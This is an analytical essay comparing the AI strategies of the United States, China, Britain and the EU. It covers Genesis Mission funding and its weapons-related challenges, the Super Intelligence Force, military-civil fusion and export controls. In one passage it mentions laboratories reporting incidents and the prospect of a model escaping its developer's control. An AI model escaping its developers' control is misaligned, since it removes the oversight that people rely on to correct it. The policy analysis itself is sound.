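When Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, the White House compared its scale to the Manhattan Project's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race*. Its purpose was mixed from the start. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* lists energy dominance, national security and faster discovery as the aims of the mission's early funding. Its central shared computing system is called the American Science and Security Platform.

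The mission has since grown to more than 15 agencies, and its list of research challenges from 26 to 33, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research*. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* sorts them into five groups:

- four challenges on health, such as the causes of chronic disease and childhood cancer;
- five on industry, such as chips and critical minerals;
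- seven on energy and infrastructure;
- eight on discovery, from particle physics to old telescope data;
- nine on protecting the nation.

The last group is the largest, with just over a quarter of the list. Three of its nine challenges are about making weapons. In one, the War Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, want to cut the development time for conventional and nuclear weapon components from years to months. In another, AI would invent and test ways to purify plutonium, shortening a process from months to days. The third would speed up nuclear weapons research, design and production generally, with people still responsible for the most serious technical judgements. Most of the other six are defensive, such as detecting engineered pathogens or tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion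 to the country that made the bomb.

The headings governments use for their AI work are a poor guide to its purpose. The Energy Department puts the design of weapon components under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats". The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the same work under "Building American Industrial Strength".

It is also unclear what the $5 billion budget covers. The White House describes it as commitments from across the government, while Skinner, of the innovation group SSTI, reports it as the maximum that 278 Energy Department awards could total. Smith (2026) reports in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* that universities lead 168 of those projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The War Department expects to commit over $200 million in the 2026 budget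 year and over $1.3 billion in 2027. This money would make up about 30% of the $5 billion if it is included in that figure, or about 23% of the combined total if it is additional.

Neither figure measures how much of the mission is military. The War Department's main project is on biosecurity, and its laboratories will also help screen drugs for civilian patients, while the NNSA's weapons work is in the Energy Department's budget. The War Department still expects to benefit. It is contributing aerospace and sensor data that could help with propulsion and autonomous systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD contributes aerospace, sensor data to federal AI-for-science initiative*.

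Some of the money for science may not be new. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, reports that members of Congress cited a *Nature* article alleging that about $1.5 billion of National Science Foundation funding was going to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Kratsios replied that the White House doesn't choose which of the foundation's proposals get funding, and referred questions about the allocation to the foundation. According to the physics organisation AIP, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, likes the mission but said that the administration had proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science by 7% and had fired world-class scientists. If the critics are right, the $5 billion overstates how much more the government is spending on science.

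None of the Genesis Mission's 33 challenges is to build AGI. The mission depends on companies for frontier models. The Department of Energy says partners have promised over $800 million in computing, access to models, expertise and money. Google's share includes $40 million of cloud credits and AI use for researchers. In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), an industry executive says companies contribute now because they expect revenue later. The companies therefore have a commercial goal within the government's scientific programme.

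### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a committee that coordinates policy. It has no known models or data centres of its own. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had argued with Anthropic. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

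The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group's first act was to ask the president's science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity and infrastructure, in biology and other research with military uses, and in the control of models.

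Clayton will help run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for laboratories to report break-ins and other incidents to the government. The leaders told companies not to delay such reports, but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

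An intelligence chief chairs the force and a Pentagon official receives the incident reports, so it will probably treat AI as a security matter first. But its tasks so far give little sign of a bid for dominance, because any government would want to know when a model had escaped its developer's control.

Responsibility for judging the models may also be changing. Staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and safety were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the request raised concerns about the centre's independence. Technical staff who answer to the president's office might find it harder to report that a politically important model is unsafe, but the arrangement might also get a warning to the president sooner.

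### One American goal or several?

In its June 2026 fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House claims to have "one goal", which is to deploy the best and safest technology quickly to defeat any threat. But the administration's two main programmes differ on the five questions about priorities.

| | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Genesis Mission |
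|---|---|---|
| Who gets the strongest model first? | The public, with the military meant to follow within 30 days | Companies decide what to offer researchers |
| What may researchers publish? | Little about how forces use AI | Much of the civilian work; nuclear weapons designs stay secret |
| Who can order a halt? | Commanders, but not suppliers | The Energy Department and the White House |
| Where does the computing power go? | To running companies' models for staff; secure data centres are planned | To projects on the 33 challenges |
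| What counts as finished? | Nothing, because the advantage has to be "enduring" | Some targets have dates, such as halving the time to develop a drug within ten years |

These answers describe several competing goals. American officials agree that the country should stay ahead of China but disagree on the purpose of that lead. The cases in which their aims conflicted don't show a single primary goal.

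In December 2025 Trump said that the chipmaker Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government got 25% of the revenue. That decision put trade ahead of security, and no version of the dominance plan would include such a sale. In June 2026 the government put security first when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. The Pentagon put control over its suppliers ahead of having the strongest AI in its own dispute with Anthropic, when it gave up easy access to one of the best models rather than accept a supplier's limits.

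"Military dominance" therefore describes the Pentagon's stated goal better than it describes what the whole government is doing. The United States is seeking a military advantage while relying on a commercial industry that it mostly leaves free to sell to everyone. This approach could change quickly if officials became convinced that a decisive weapon was close.

### China

China's published plans put the economy first more clearly than America's do. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for its AI Plus policy. New AI devices and agents should reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for spreading AI, as Ding would recommend, though adoption is easy to exaggerate.

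China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 combines several aims. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan, from October 2025, called for AI Plus throughout the economy and for "extraordinary measures" to end the country's dependence on foreign chips, machine tools and basic software. They also called for the armed forces to make more use of AI.

Military–civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, connects these aims. Under this policy, civilian firms, universities and the armed forces are supposed to share technology, staff and facilities. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) studied 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of the equipment came from private technology companies. For comparison, a state fund for the AI industry began in 2025 with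 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) to invest over several years.

China's policy of military-civil fusion shows that its army expects to benefit from civilian AI, as the Pentagon does with GenAI.mil. It does not prove that China's civilian AI is really military, although American officials often treat it as proof. The policy matters more when a rival is judging what a Chinese data centre is for, because a company that serves ordinary customers may also have to help the army.

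Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their best models, which is a strange thing for a state to allow if it wants a lead that nobody can match. On 16 October 2026, however, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

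The exemptions suit a country that wants foreign customers and influence. But once a licensing office exists, a later government can tighten the list. If Chinese developers suddenly stopped publishing model weights, that would be one of the better signs that China's priorities had changed.

### Is China racing?

Specialists disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI. Eric Schmidt and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that American companies were fixated on superhuman AI while China was putting existing AI to use. Earlier that year, though, the think tank Schmidt founded had recommended Manhattan-style programmes. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is set on reaching superintelligence.

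William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think China takes AGI seriously and is pursuing it by several routes, including research inspired by the brain and AI that learns through robots. Much of this work falls outside large language models. Among Chinese executives, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, describes AGI as his company's aim, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence.

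Part of the disagreement is about translation. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Depending on the translation, the statement can be read as evidence of a race to AGI or as industrial policy.

Another question is whether a company's plans reflect the state's. Alibaba's plans show that a large Chinese firm is trying to build superintelligence, as several American firms are. They don't show that Xi has ordered this or would use superintelligence to dominate other countries.

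China's shortage of advanced chips is the main difficulty in judging what it puts first. A government without enough chips to win a race would be wise to concentrate on applications even if it badly wanted to win. China's present behaviour is therefore good evidence of its current plan but weak evidence of what it would do with ten times as many chips. Putting most of those chips into one secret laboratory would support Hannas and Chang's view, while giving them to hospitals and factories would support Schmidt and Xu's.

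China could also want a military advantage without wanting dominance. To take Taiwan or keep the US Navy away from its coast, it would need to be stronger only in one region at one time. An American strategist who treats every Chinese military project as part of a bid for world domination would overestimate the threat to the United States, and might still underestimate the threat to Taiwan.

### Britain and the European Union

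Britain can't expect to dominate the United States or China with AI, so it seeks military advantage within an alliance, alongside a larger economic programme. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aims for growth, better public services and twenty times as much public computing power for research by 2030. In June 2025 the government set aside £2 billion for the plan, and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. That month it also promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027.

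The government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to put more weight on crime and national security. Its main international proposal on AI is now the Manchester Compact.

The European Union has the most ambitious plans for shared scientific machines. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. Of this, €20 billion would help build up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". This is the loosest use of CERN's name, because the gigafactories would be public-private ventures that also serve companies, with no ban on military work and no general duty to publish. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing body so that it could support the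 gigafactories.

A smaller scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), is closer to the original. It is meant to give scientists in many countries computing power, data and training. The Commission started a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, about 0.5% of the sum planned for gigafactories and less than a tenth of what CERN spends in a year. By budget, the EU puts its industry first, science second and the military well behind, although member states run their own armed forces and pay for most military AI themselves.

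### How goals drift and mix

Trump's June memorandum already includes some of the measures a government would need to turn a partnership into the bid for decisive advantage that Barnett and Scher worry about. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also calls for high-security computing centres and a test range for military AI, and offers companies help with vetting their staff. Agencies must try to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy, unless the agencies grant a waiver of up to a year.

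Each measure has an ordinary justification, such as a reliable supply or protection from spies, but together they would make it easier for a later president to take over frontier development. The steps still missing are keeping the best models from the public, compelling companies that now take part willingly, and moving most of the country's chips into automated AI research for the state. These would be much harder to justify as good purchasing.

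Outsiders might not notice the change. The memorandum cancelled President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security and the accompanying guidance. That guidance had listed forbidden uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump ordered new rules within 90 days, along with a classified annex. The annex may contain equally strict limits, but the public cannot check.

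The Genesis Mission shows how a scientific programme can take on more weapons work. In June 2026 Trump ordered the energy secretary to use the mission to develop AI for national security. A month later the War Department was among the new partners, and it expects its contribution to grow more than sixfold in a year. But the mission had both civilian and military customers from its first day, and the Energy Department and its predecessors have designed nuclear weapons since the 1940s. The balance between civilian and military work could change, particularly if budgets for ordinary science keep shrinking and laboratories have to look for military money.

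Mixing military and civilian goals can also help civilian research. Drug researchers may get to use military laboratories, and the Energy Department hopes its new way of developing nuclear materials will help make chemicals and aircraft. The goals conflict when a cancer researcher and a weapons designer need the same supercomputer in the same week, and the list of 33 challenges isn't ranked by priority.

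Europe is going through the same change more openly. The law behind Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, limits it to civilian uses. In July 2025 the Commission proposed letting its successor, which would start in 2028, also fund research with military uses, partly because of Russia's war against Ukraine. Governments and the European Parliament have to agree first, so researchers who object can try to stop it.

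Congress could make the American version as visible, without revealing any weapon design, by requiring the Energy Department to publish each year how many hours of Genesis computing time went to weapons and how many to everything else.
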